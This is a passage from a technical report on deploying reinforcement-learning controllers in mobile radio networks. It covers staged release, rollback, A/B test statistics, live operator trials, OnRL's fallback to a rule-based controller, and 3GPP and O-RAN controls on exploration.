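p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly p favours the best action. If two schemes have values of 3.6 and 3.5, the better one gets a probability of 52% at τ = 1 and 73% at τ = 0.1. Training then adjusts the student's probabilities, q(a), to minimise the sum of p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)] over all actions and recorded states. A low temperature widens the gap between the teacher's probabilities when the values are close, as they often are for neighbouring schemes.

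In three simulated test scenarios, the teacher delivered an average of 12% more data per user than the usual rule. The smallest student stayed within 0.6% of the teacher's throughput. A network of the same size trained directly by reinforcement learning fell 10% to 25% short of the teacher, enough to cancel most or all of the gain. The small network could therefore represent a good policy, but training it directly did not produce one. The paper reports model sizes but no decision times on baseband hardware, so it does not confirm that the students meet the 100-microsecond limit.

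Distillation can also reduce exploration on live users, because an operator can train several specialist teachers separately, for example in a laboratory, on drive tests and in simulators, and then merge them into one student. The smallest student made from three such teachers delivered 2.2% to 2.8% less data than they did. The student itself needs testing before release, because a good result for a teacher does not rule out errors in the student.

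### The cost of stale data

When acting and training run separately, the learner always works with records from older versions of the policy. In the Ericsson system, 40 actors producing 132 records a second each would take about 50 minutes to fill the shared memory, and the learner would broadcast almost 600 sets of weights in that time.

Q-learning can use records from older policy versions because it is off-policy. If an old version picked scheme 14 and earned a reward of 3.5, the record is still valid evidence about scheme 14, even if the current version would pick scheme 12. The learner also recalculates the target each time it uses the record. If its highest value estimate for the next state has risen from 20 to 22, the target rises from 3.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 21.5 to 3.5 + 0.9 × 22 = 23.3.

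On-policy methods such as PPO lack this tolerance for old records. You et al. describe their framework as compatible with PPO, but the learner would then have to correct old records with importance weights, which become noisy as the policy versions diverge.

No off-policy method can correct a record of a network that has since changed. The prototype's small pool helps because, at one record per slot, it holds about four seconds of experience, so records from a moving receiver disappear soon after it stops. For an antenna that changes its tilt six times a day, the same pool would hold almost two years of data. A designer should therefore limit the pool by the age of its records instead of their number, even though this leaves a tilt learner with few records.

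The inputs to a live decision become stale too. The Ericsson link-adaptation policy gives old feedback less weight:

adjusted feedback = feedback × (1 − age/W)

Feedback is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. It loses weight as it ages and counts as zero once its age exceeds W. With W at 20 milliseconds, a success counts as 0.75 after 5 milliseconds and 0.25 after 15. This discounting matters most for bursty traffic, where a phone's last transmission may have happened under quite different radio conditions.

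### One update from start to finish

Fast updates suit link adaptation but make it hard to judge the policy. Decoupling-DQN installs 172,800 sets of weights a day. A daily KPI measures an average over all of them, and the version running at midnight could be much worse than that average. The operator has to hold a version fixed to judge it, but training can continue on a copy.

Li, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *RLOps*, set out a life cycle for reinforcement learning in O-RAN, an architecture whose open interfaces let operators combine equipment and software from different suppliers. They recommend recording which data, settings and code produced each policy, releasing it to a limited group first, and keeping earlier versions to revert to. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar sequence of tests. The table below applies these recommendations to a single update of a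 tilt policy and adds the steps the sources do not specify.

| Step | What the operator does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Runs version 7 unchanged for a set period and labels its records | Li and colleagues cover the labelling; the fixed period is general engineering practice |
| Train | Improves a copy, version 8, outside the network | The prototypes of You and colleagues and Ericsson |
| Test offline | Estimates version 8's performance from logs, then tries it in a simulator or digital twin | *Deep Reinforcement Learning* |
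| Run without acting | Feeds live observations to version 8 while version 7 stays in control | *Deep Reinforcement Learning* and Lu and colleagues |
| Release to a few cells | Lets version 8 control some cells and compares them with cells on version 7 | Li and colleagues; the size and length of the trial are general practice |
| Decide | Installs version 8 everywhere or restores version 7 | Lu and colleagues describe restoring an earlier version; the thresholds are general practice |

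The prototypes cover only the training step. Lu and colleagues report that studies of deep reinforcement learning for O-RAN have not yet demonstrated the whole chain from detecting a change in the network to validating a new policy. They also found no common rules for when to promote a policy version or how to roll it back.

### Running a policy without letting it act

Engineers call the fourth step shadow mode. It exposes version 8 to live data and timing at no risk to users. According to Lu and colleagues, it can reveal missed deadlines, actions the equipment does not support and violations of limits, and it shows how often the two versions disagree.

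*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested how much shadow mode adds to isolated testing of software updates for embodied agents such as robots. Shadow mode found an average of 17 cases per run of changed policy behaviour that isolated tests had missed. It also found 8 cases of unstable retries, a fault that appeared only under live timing. A radio controller with a half-millisecond deadline could have similar timing faults, though the numbers would differ.

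Shadow mode can't show whether the new policy improves service, because nobody observes the results of actions the network didn't carry out. It also tests the policy only in states the old one creates. Suppose version 7 keeps an antenna at 4° and version 8 proposes 5° at every decision. The antenna stays at 4°, so the operator never sees whether version 8 would stop at 5° or continue to 10°. Giving version 8 control of its first cells is therefore still an experiment on users.

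### Limited release and rollback

A limited release, often called a canary, reduces the harm from a bad update but also delays a good one. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, measured this trade-off on 13 data streams, eight real and five partly artificial. Their controller can retrain a prediction model, alert an operator or restore the previous model, and each retrained model must pass a two-stage canary. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than the penalty for one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved results on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher retraining penalties, the full controller beat three simpler strategies on four streams, though only within a limited range of penalties on each.

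The study used prediction tasks, in which a bad model makes errors only until it is replaced. A bad tilt policy also leaves antennas in poor positions, and restoring version 7's weights does not move them back. A canary should therefore be more useful for tilt than the study suggests, and less useful for link adaptation, where the next decision comes a millisecond later and undoes most of the harm. Rollback can also fail, and in *Governed Capability Evolution* it succeeded 78.3% of the time when noise disturbed the sensors.

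The right response to a rollback depends on its cause. After a rollback caused by a poor model, Sadeghian and colleagues' controller waits before retraining, but can retrain early if performance becomes bad enough. If corrupted input data caused the rollback, the controller blocks retraining until the data look normal or a time limit expires, because a new model would learn from the same faulty data. In a mobile network, a broken counter in the base station could corrupt the data. The operator would then have to remove the counter's records from the learner's memory, which is possible only if each record has a label.

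Their controller also keeps one clock for input data, which it can check immediately, and another for accuracy, which it can judge only up to the time for which results have arrived. If a network's KPI reports arrive a day late, the controller can't judge the canary's performance today until tomorrow, but it can stop the canary at once if readings are missing or impossible.

### How much data a comparison needs

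The length of a limited release depends on how small a difference the operator wants to detect. Suppose one group of cells runs the old policy and another runs the new one, each group provides n cell-days of data, and a single reading has a standard deviation σ of 10% of the KPI's average. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).

At the usual 5% significance level, a difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. To detect a true change δ in 80% of trials, the change has to lie another 0.84 beyond that threshold, or 2.8 in all. Solving for n gives

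n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

| Change in KPI | Cell-days per group | Duration with 20 cells per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 1 day |
| 5% | 63 | 4 days |
| 2% | 392 | 20 days |
| 1% | 1,568 | 79 days |

Halving the change to be detected quadruples the data required, and so does doubling the noise. Serious harm shows up within a day, while a modest improvement takes weeks to confirm. An operator can therefore set a short deadline for rollback and a much longer one for promotion. Both versions have to stay fixed throughout the comparison, but in the 20 days needed to detect a 2% change, the Ericsson learner would broadcast about 340,000 sets of weights.

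More cells shorten the trial but expose more users. Adjusting for each cell's history can also shorten it, because some cells are always busier or better placed than others. If earlier readings explain 64% of the variation between cell-days, the number of cell-days needed to detect a 2% change falls from 392 to about 141.

The groups also have to run at the same time. If traffic falls every July, a policy installed on July 1 will seem to reduce congestion. Sadeghian and colleagues point out that conditions can change during a canary's comparison period. Measuring both versions at the same time removes the effects of changes that affect both equally, but a July result may not hold in September.

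### Interference between groups

The calculation assumes that all readings are independent and that one group's policy does not affect the other group. Neighbouring cells violate both assumptions. Suppose the new policy raises a cell's own throughput by 2%, but interference lowers it by 3% if all of the cell's neighbours use the policy. In a trial that assigns half the cells at random, about half of each cell's neighbours use it, so cells in both groups lose about 1.5%. The loss cancels out in the comparison, so the measured gain is 2%. After a full release, every cell gains 2% and loses 3%, so throughput falls by 1%. Collecting more data in the trial would make the operator more confident in the 2% estimate without correcting it.

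Tests on social networks have the same problem because users influence their friends. Researchers often assign whole clusters of users to one version, so that most neighbours share it. For antennas, a cluster could be a town with few radio links to the next. But cells in one town share weather, events and traffic, which makes their readings less informative. With 20 cells per cluster and a correlation of 0.2 between their readings, the number of cell-days needed rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. Detecting a 2% change then takes about 1,880 cell-days per group, or 19 days with five towns in each group.

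With so few clusters, the groups may also differ from the start. *Minimizing Interference and Selection Bias in Network Experiment Design* (Fatemi and Zheleva, 2020) shows that assigning clusters at random can leave the two groups with different kinds of users. Its method matches similar clusters before assigning them, which reduced errors considerably on several real datasets. An operator could pair towns by size, terrain and traffic, then deploy the new policy in one town from each pair.

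Alternatively, the whole area can switch between the two versions, for instance every other day. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) notes that this works less well when effects carry over from one period to the next. This would happen with tilt, because each version starts from the antenna positions set by the other. The operator could discard the first hours of data after each switch, or reset the antennas, but the test would then take more days. Tests of link adaptation could switch every few minutes, because its effects carry over for a much shorter time.

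### Checking too often

An operator who checks the results every day and stops as soon as they seem significant will often draw the wrong conclusion. With 20 equally spaced checks at the 5% level, a new policy that makes no difference has about a 25% chance of appearing significantly better or worse at least once. The calculation for 392 cell-days assumes a single check at the end.

A similar problem arises when a learner keeps producing new versions. Suppose it produces 20 updates that change nothing, and the operator tests each one properly. Each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better, so the chance that at least one passes is 40%. A simple correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 20 tests, this raises the data needed to detect a 2% change from 392 to about 750 cell-days per group. Sequential tests, which are designed for repeated checks, usually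 need less data. The operator can still check for serious harm every day, using a separate, stricter threshold.

Li and colleagues warn against judging a controller by its total reward alone. A learner may raise the reward without improving service, and the total doesn't show how another policy would have done in the same period. They suggest periodic trials against a well-understood baseline. The trusted policy could serve as this baseline if it permanently controlled a small group of cells. Without such a group, undetected losses could add up from version to version, as in the k-shield example.

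### When to replace a working model

*Efficient Self-Learning and Model Versioning for AI-native O-RAN Edge* (Bensalem, Gentzen and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision to install an update as its own learning problem. The simulation covered six models for control loops at three timescales: under 10 milliseconds, 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and over 1 second. Each major release made a model about 2% more accurate, 2% less stable and 7% faster. A Q-learning agent decided whether to install each release, and its reward rose with accuracy and fell with delay and instability.

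The researchers compared this agent with four simple strategies: always update, never update, update at random, and update when the server's load is below half its maximum. Always updating gave the highest accuracy and the lowest stability. For the fastest loops, the agent mostly kept the old models, which preserved stability but reduced accuracy. For the slower loops, it updated more readily and achieved higher accuracy than the random and load-based strategies, with comparable stability.

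Always updating also gave the lowest typical delay, because newer models ran faster. But starting a new copy of a model took 100 milliseconds in the middle group, and delays there varied more than under most other strategies. An operator with a strict latency limit might therefore prefer to update less often, even if updating reduces the average delay.

These results depend on a trade-off that the researchers built into the simulation. Every release was more accurate than the last, so the agent never had to detect a bad one. A catalogue also gave the agent each version's accuracy and stability. A network operator would first have to measure these, and measuring a 2% improvement could take several weeks, by which time the learner would have produced many newer versions.

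## Operating networks: field trials and standards

In 2026, several operators ran learned radio software on traffic from paying customers. Ericsson supplied the software for trials at Optus in Australia, Orange in Spain, T-Mobile in the United States and SoftBank in Japan, and Nokia supplied it for a trial at O2 in London. All four Ericsson trials tested link adaptation, where a bad choice does little harm because the next decision comes about a millisecond later. The companies have published performance gains but very little about how the software learns or what takes over if it fails.

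### Link adaptation on live traffic

The Optus trial has the clearest connection to reinforcement learning. In a March 4 press release, Ericsson (2026) calls reinforcement learning the "core technology" of a feature that replaces static rules for choosing transmission settings. The model runs on the base station's existing hardware. At the single site in the trial, cell throughput rose by more than 20% in medium to poor radio conditions. Optus planned to extend the feature to more sites in the second half of the year. In September, *AI-RAN gets real* (Blackman, 2026) reported that Optus was seeing gains on its live network.

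The press release omits the length of the trial, the gain in good radio conditions, and how the companies made the comparison. If daily readings vary by 10%, as in the earlier sample-size examples, four cell-days under each version are enough to detect a 20% gain. A site with three cells collects those in four days, two per version. But one site can't show how much the gain varies between sites, and a simple before-and-after comparison would also include the effect of any change in traffic.

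Ericsson doesn't disclose whether the Optus model kept learning after installation, whether it explored on live users, or what would replace it if it performed badly. In its release, Ericsson mentions "real-time AI inferencing", which means only that a trained model was making the decisions. The model may have been frozen, Ericsson may have retrained it elsewhere and installed new versions, or it may have explored in the live cell. These possibilities carry very different risks for users. A frozen model makes no exploratory transmissions, but a model that makes 1,000 decisions a second and explores in 1% of them makes 864,000 a day.

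According to TeleSemana's *SoftBank y Ericsson prueban con éxito la integración de IA* (2026), Ericsson trained a link adaptation model on real network data, and the companies then tested it on SoftBank's commercial 5G network. Compared with conventional link adaptation, spectral efficiency (the data carried per unit of spectrum) rose by up to 25% and users' download throughput by up to 50%, with an average gain of 10% for both. Training on network data reduces the need to explore on users, though it doesn't rule out further learning after installation.

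In May, T-Mobile and Ericsson began what Ericsson (2026) describes as large-scale commercial trials on live traffic, with gains of up to 15%. Ericsson describes the model as a neural network that predicts rapidly changing radio conditions. This doesn't show which method T-Mobile's version used, because deep Q-networks also make predictions, by estimating the reward of each choice, as do many networks trained without reinforcement learning. De Looper (2026) notes in *Ericsson AI in RAN* that the models fit into existing radios and baseband units, so operators don't have to replace hardware.

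The Orange trial took place on a live 5G network in Madrid in July and used the same kind of link-adaptation feature. Telecompaper's summary, *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial*, gives no performance figure and mentions neither reinforcement learning nor a fallback. In December, ADSLZone's *Orange empieza a usar IA en su red móvil 5G+* (2026) reported that Orange was starting to use AI in its mobile network and that speeds could rise by more than 20%. "Could rise" suggests that the figure describes a favourable case, and the SoftBank results show that such a case can be far from the average.

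### Nokia and O2 at London Paddington

According to TeleSemana's *O2 y Nokia completan una prueba de IA en la red 5G* (2026), Nokia's software at O2 analyses network conditions, anticipates changes in demand and redistributes spectrum and capacity without manual intervention. O2 tested it at one site at Paddington station. Jackson's *O2 UK trial Nokia's AI-powered radio access network* (2026) reports that the site served customers throughout the trial. Spectral efficiency improved by about 20%. O2 also reported significantly higher throughput at busy times, with stable accessibility and reliability, but gave no figures for these.

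Neither account of the trial identifies the learning method, and software that anticipates demand need not use reinforcement learning. It could forecast traffic with a conventional statistical model and apply a fixed rule to the forecast, in which case it would never explore.

| | Optus and Ericsson | Orange Spain and Ericsson | O2 and Nokia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Link adaptation | Link adaptation | Allocation of radio resources by predicted demand |
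| Place | One site | Madrid | One site, London Paddington |
| Duration | Undisclosed | July 2026, length not stated | Undisclosed |
| Comparison | Apparently static rules, method undisclosed | Not stated | Undisclosed |
| Result | Over 20% more cell throughput in medium to poor conditions | Speeds "can rise" by over 20% | About 20% higher spectral efficiency |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Not stated | Undisclosed |
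| Learning or exploration after installation | Undisclosed | Not stated | Undisclosed |
| Fallback | Undisclosed | Not stated | Undisclosed |

The missing details matter more for safety than for performance. Service could be much worse for short periods even with an average gain of 20%. Among the published results, only O2's statement about stable accessibility addresses this, and it gives no number or time scale, so brief failures remain possible.

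### How widely operators use learned control

Learned control has spread well beyond single test sites. Tomás (2026), in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*, counted about 15 Ericsson customers with live deployments or trials in September. In November, Ericsson's chief technology officer, Erik Ekudden, estimated that about 60,000 nodes were running AI in the RAN, with gains of 20% to 25% from the first models. ComSoc Techblog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* compares this with a report in the trade publication Light Reading of a gain of around 10% from AI link adaptation across 60,000 base stations. The blog found no Ericsson document that reconciles the two figures.

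The SoftBank trial suggests an explanation, since its best result for spectral efficiency was 25% and its average was 10%. Ericsson's researchers also obtained about 10% when they simulated a reinforcement learning policy for link adaptation, although the commercial model may be a different one.

The 60,000 nodes may not be running reinforcement learning, because "AI in the RAN" covers any learned model. It is unknown how many of them, if any, explore on live users.

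### OnRL: learning during live video calls

The best detailed public account of a system that kept learning on real users is older and comes from outside the RAN. *OnRL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a learner that set the bitrate of mobile video calls on Taobao Live, a service of the Chinese company Alibaba. Liu and colleagues later adapted OnRL for their comparison with OnSlicing. OnRL controlled an application, deciding how much video data a phone should send. It did not control a base station's antennas or spectrum, and it affected other users' service only through the congestion its own traffic caused.

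About every 50 milliseconds, the learner reads the packet loss, delay and throughput of the call and picks one of 25 bitrates between 0.1 and 2.5 Mbit/s. Its reward is

r = 50 × throughput − 50 × loss − 10 × delay − 30 × change in throughput

with each term summed over the packets in the interval. The last term discourages sudden jumps in picture quality. The learner also receives the gap between the bitrate it requested and the one the phone actually sent, because a video encoder can't follow the request exactly. If the gap exceeds 0.5 Mbit/s, that decision counts only half as much in training. This serves the same purpose as telling a shielded learner which action the shield executed.

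OnRL decouples updates from decisions at two speeds. During a call, the current policy keeps choosing bitrates while the system collects records in batches of 32, which takes about 1.6 seconds, and trains on them in the background. Every user has a separate model. Once a day, usually in the early morning, a server merges these models by averaging their weights. A new user gets the plain average of all K models, and an existing user gets

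W_new = p × W_own + (1 − p) × average of the other models

where W stands for the weights and p is the share given to the user's own experience. In a laboratory test with eight models, calls stalled 0.27% of the time with p at 0.4, compared with 2.25% for the plain average and 4.09% for the user's own model alone. The test used only three recorded network traces, so the best value of p is uncertain. The published update procedure has no staged release, so a faulty merged model would reach every user the next morning.

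### OnRL's fallback

The trusted policy in OnRL is Google Congestion Control (GCC), a rule-based method that many video-call services use. OnRL switches to GCC when delays start to grow. Its detector compares how far apart consecutive packets arrive with how far apart they left. If two packets leave 20 milliseconds apart and arrive 24 milliseconds apart, the 4-millisecond difference suggests that a queue is building up. The detector adds up these differences with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, starting with the most recent.

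Suppose the last three differences were 1, 2 and 4 milliseconds. The weighted sum is 4/2 + 2/4 + 1/8 = 2.625. If the threshold is 2, GCC takes over and lowers the bitrate. The learner resumes when delays stop growing.

The threshold γ adapts to each network:

γ ← γ + k (|D| − γ)

where D is the weighted sum and k is a constant. With k at 0.1, the threshold in the example rises from 2 to about 2.06. An adaptive threshold avoids constant false alarms on a network whose delays always fluctuate. It also has a drawback if k is positive, because growing delays gradually raise the threshold towards their own level. A small random dip in D can then return control to the learner while the queue is still growing.

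OnRL also penalizes each switch to GCC by multiplying the weight on delay in the reward by 2 to the power of latency/10, so the multiplier doubles with every additional 10 units of latency. Like the penalty that Mao and colleagues used for their servers, this keeps the learner from relying on the trusted policy to correct its mistakes. The learner runs on a remote server, so the phone has a second fallback: it returns to its built-in controller if the connection to that server fails or call quality stays poor.

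Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the GCC fallback only on a laboratory testbed, because Taobao Live did not allow tests of separate components on its users. In a one-hour run, the fallback reduced the stall rate from 2.30% to 0.99% and packet loss from 5.05% to 1.84%, while throughput fell from 0.96 to 0.93 Mbit/s. GCC took control 17 times for a total of only 28 seconds of the hour, almost half of it in one period about ten minutes after the start. A short, well-timed intervention can therefore prevent a large share of the harm, at least in a task where the trusted policy can correct the situation within seconds.

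### Results on real users

The field test lasted a month and covered 543 hours of video from 151 users in 30 cities. In each session, the existing WebRTC controller, which uses GCC, ran for the first ten minutes and OnRL ran afterwards. A stall was a packet round trip longer than 300 milliseconds.

| Sessions | Stall rate, existing controller | Stall rate, OnRL |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.04% | 1.75% |
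| On 4G | 2.14% | 0.67% |
| On Wi-Fi | 2.05% | 2.13% |
| Fluctuating network | 8.23% | 2.27% |
| Stable network | 0.14% | 1.13% |

With OnRL, stalls fell by 14% overall, packet loss by 23.5% and round-trip time by 10%, while throughput stayed almost the same. The improvement came from difficult network conditions. On stable networks, which made up 63% of the sessions, the stall rate was eight times as high as with the existing controller. Zhang and colleagues suggest that OnRL sent too much data when it explored on these networks. OnRL met the first definition of safety, performing at least as well as the trusted policy, on average but not in most sessions. Its fallback couldn't prevent this because the detector responds to growing delays and doesn't check whether the existing controller would have done better.

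The figures for fluctuating and stable networks also need some caution, because weighting them by the stated shares of sessions gives an overall stall rate of 3.1% for the existing controller, not the reported 2.04%. Differences in session length could explain the gap.

The fixed order of the two controllers is a more serious problem. Users whose calls went badly may have hung up within the first ten minutes, and their stalls would then count only against the existing controller. A random order would have avoided this bias. The published averages also cover the whole month, so they don't show how much worse service was while the learner was inexperienced. New users started with a model merged from other users' experience.

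The field test shows that a learner can explore during real calls without making average service worse when a rule-based policy is ready to take over. This result doesn't apply directly to a base station, because a poor antenna tilt affects everyone in the cell and neighbouring cells for hours, while a poor bitrate affects mainly one call and lasts only until the next decision, 50 milliseconds later.

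Some researchers have since tried to avoid live exploration even for video calls. *Mowgli* (2024) presents a method for the same bitrate task that learns from records of the existing controller's decisions. This avoids experimenting on callers, but the method is subject to the limits of logged data.

### Digital twins and human approval

For controllers that need to explore, Ericsson describes having the learner explore first in a digital twin and then, to a limited extent, in the live network. Engineers can use the twin to discard clearly bad settings before they affect users. If they rule out 15 of 20 candidate tilts, for example, the learner has only five left to try on the live antenna.

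How much this helps depends on the twin's errors. The operator misses an improvement if the twin underestimates a good tilt, and exposes live users to a bad tilt if the twin overestimates it. On the Atlas prototype, for example, the first live configuration delivered much lower service quality than a corrected simulator had predicted. Live exploration after a twin therefore still needs a fallback, and comparing live results with the twin's predictions can help trigger it. If the twin predicted 96% coverage and the antenna delivers 91%, the operator has reason to stop even if 91% is acceptable, because the twin's predictions for the remaining candidates may be equally wrong.

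Deutsche Telekom requires a person to approve critical changes. This is practical for slow tasks. An operator that makes six tilt decisions a day in each of 1,000 cells makes 6,000 decisions a day. If 2% of them are critical and each review takes five minutes, the reviews take ten hours a day. In link adaptation, a person can approve the policy but not its individual decisions. A reviewer also needs evidence about what a change will do. For a tilt that nobody has tried, that evidence comes from the same twin or model that the controller used, so the reviewer may repeat the controller's mistake.

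### O-RAN's training principles

The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the O-RAN architecture, describes a machine learning workflow that includes two relevant principles. The first is that, as a best practice, some training always takes place offline, even for reinforcement learning, so a model that will learn online first learns from data collected beforehand. The second is that suppliers train and test a model before deploying it, so a completely untrained model never enters the network.

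These principles prevent the worst form of the early deficit, in which a learner begins with almost random actions on live users, but a poor learner could still be deployed. Only the test before deployment could exclude something like the half-trained tilt controller of Vannella and colleagues. That controller would pass if the operator only required it to beat random tilt changes, but fail if it had to match the existing rules.

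A test before deployment also covers only the version of the model that was tested. An online learner keeps changing after deployment, so the version in control a month later may never have passed any test. The operator can solve this by treating each update as a new deployment, with the staged release described earlier, but a learner that installs new weights every half second updates too often for this.

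O-RAN's near-real-time controller, which hosts learned applications from different suppliers, runs control loops of 10 milliseconds to a second. Link adaptation is faster than that, so it has to run inside the base station, as Ericsson's feature at Optus does. The operator then depends on the supplier's software and may have less control over the update process. Blackman reports that SK Telecom sees using such features across equipment from several suppliers as a continuing challenge.

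### Monitoring and fallback on the air interface

3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, has defined procedures for learned models on the air interface, the radio connection between phone and base station. It studied the subject in Release 18 and turned part of the work into specifications in Release 19. The specifications cover models that predict the best radio beam, predict the channel's state or locate a phone.

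Beam prediction shows how the procedures work. A base station can send a signal in many narrow beams, and normally the phone measures all of them to find the strongest. A learned model predicts the best beam from measurements of only a few. To monitor the model, the network occasionally has the phone measure the other beams and compares the prediction with the result. If the model performs badly, the network can deactivate it and fall back to the conventional procedure, or switch to another model.

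In a hypothetical example, a phone must find the best of 32 beams ten times a second. The conventional procedure measures all 32 each time, or 320 measurements a second, while the model requires only eight each time, or 80 a second. Measuring all 32 beams in one of the ten searches, to monitor the model, raises the total to 104 a second, which preserves 90% of the reduction.

Suppose the model is normally right 90% of the time, and the network deactivates it if fewer than 15 of the last 20 checks were correct. If accuracy falls to 60%, a full set of 20 checks at that accuracy has an 87% chance of triggering the fallback, but takes 20 seconds to collect. A model that is still right 90% of the time fails the same test about 1% of the time. Checking more often would detect the problem sooner but use up more of the savings.

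The fallback is reliable here because the conventional procedure doesn't depend on the model's earlier choices. After a bad prediction, the phone measures all the beams and finds the best one, and the network has no backlog to clear or antenna to move back. Beam prediction also involves no exploration in the reinforcement learning sense. A full measurement shows how good every beam was, including those the model didn't choose, whereas a tilt controller can't measure the tilts it didn't use.

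The standard provides the signals for monitoring and deactivation, but the decision to fall back depends largely on the network's own software. Two operators whose equipment supports the same procedures could therefore give users quite different protection.

### What 3GPP lets operators specify about exploration

In Release 19, 3GPP added three controls for reinforcement learning to TS 28.105, its specification for managing machine learning in mobile networks: the type of environment in which the learner trains, the permitted scope of its exploration, and the network performance it has to maintain. Earlier study drafts also discussed reinforcement learning, but their proposals are binding only if they entered the specification.

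The following table gives an invented setting for each control in a tilt-optimisation task. The settings show what each control is for and need not match the fields in the specification.

| Control | Example setting | Can software check it before acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment type | Simulator only, until the operator permits live training | Yes |
| Scope of exploration | Tilts from 3° to 6°, in 12 named cells | Yes |
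| Network performance | At least 95% of users with coverage | Only by predicting the result |

With these controls, the operator and the supplier can express limits in a common way, rather than leaving them hidden in the learner's code. An operator could send the same kind of request to tilt controllers from two suppliers, and could later check whether a harmful trial was within the permitted scope. But setting a limit through the interface doesn't guarantee that the controller will stay within it.

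The scope of exploration is simple to enforce because the controller knows which tilt it is about to set and a filter can reject 7° before the antenna moves. As long as the filter works and nothing can bypass it, exploration stays within the scope. But the scope itself may be unsafe. If it includes 6° and that tilt leaves a street without coverage, the filter will still let the learner set it.

The performance requirement is harder to enforce because coverage depends on how the network responds. Suppose the learner moves the antenna tilt from 5° to 6° and coverage falls from 97% to 93%. The new tilt is within the permitted scope, but coverage is below the required 95%. The controller can prevent this only if it predicts the fall, which requires a model of the network or an assumption about how quickly coverage changes with tilt. TS 28.105 lets the operator state the requirement, but enforcing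 it depends on methods such as shields, safe Bayesian optimisation or an exploration budget, and on the assumptions behind them.

The operator also has to specify the period over which the requirement applies, since a good daily average can hide a bad evening.

Without a reliable prediction, the controller can only respond after a violation. If the network reports its KPIs every 15 minutes, a tilt controller that acts every four hours can detect the fall to 93% and return to the old tilt well before its next decision. But a link-adaptation controller that acts every millisecond makes 900,000 decisions before the first report arrives.
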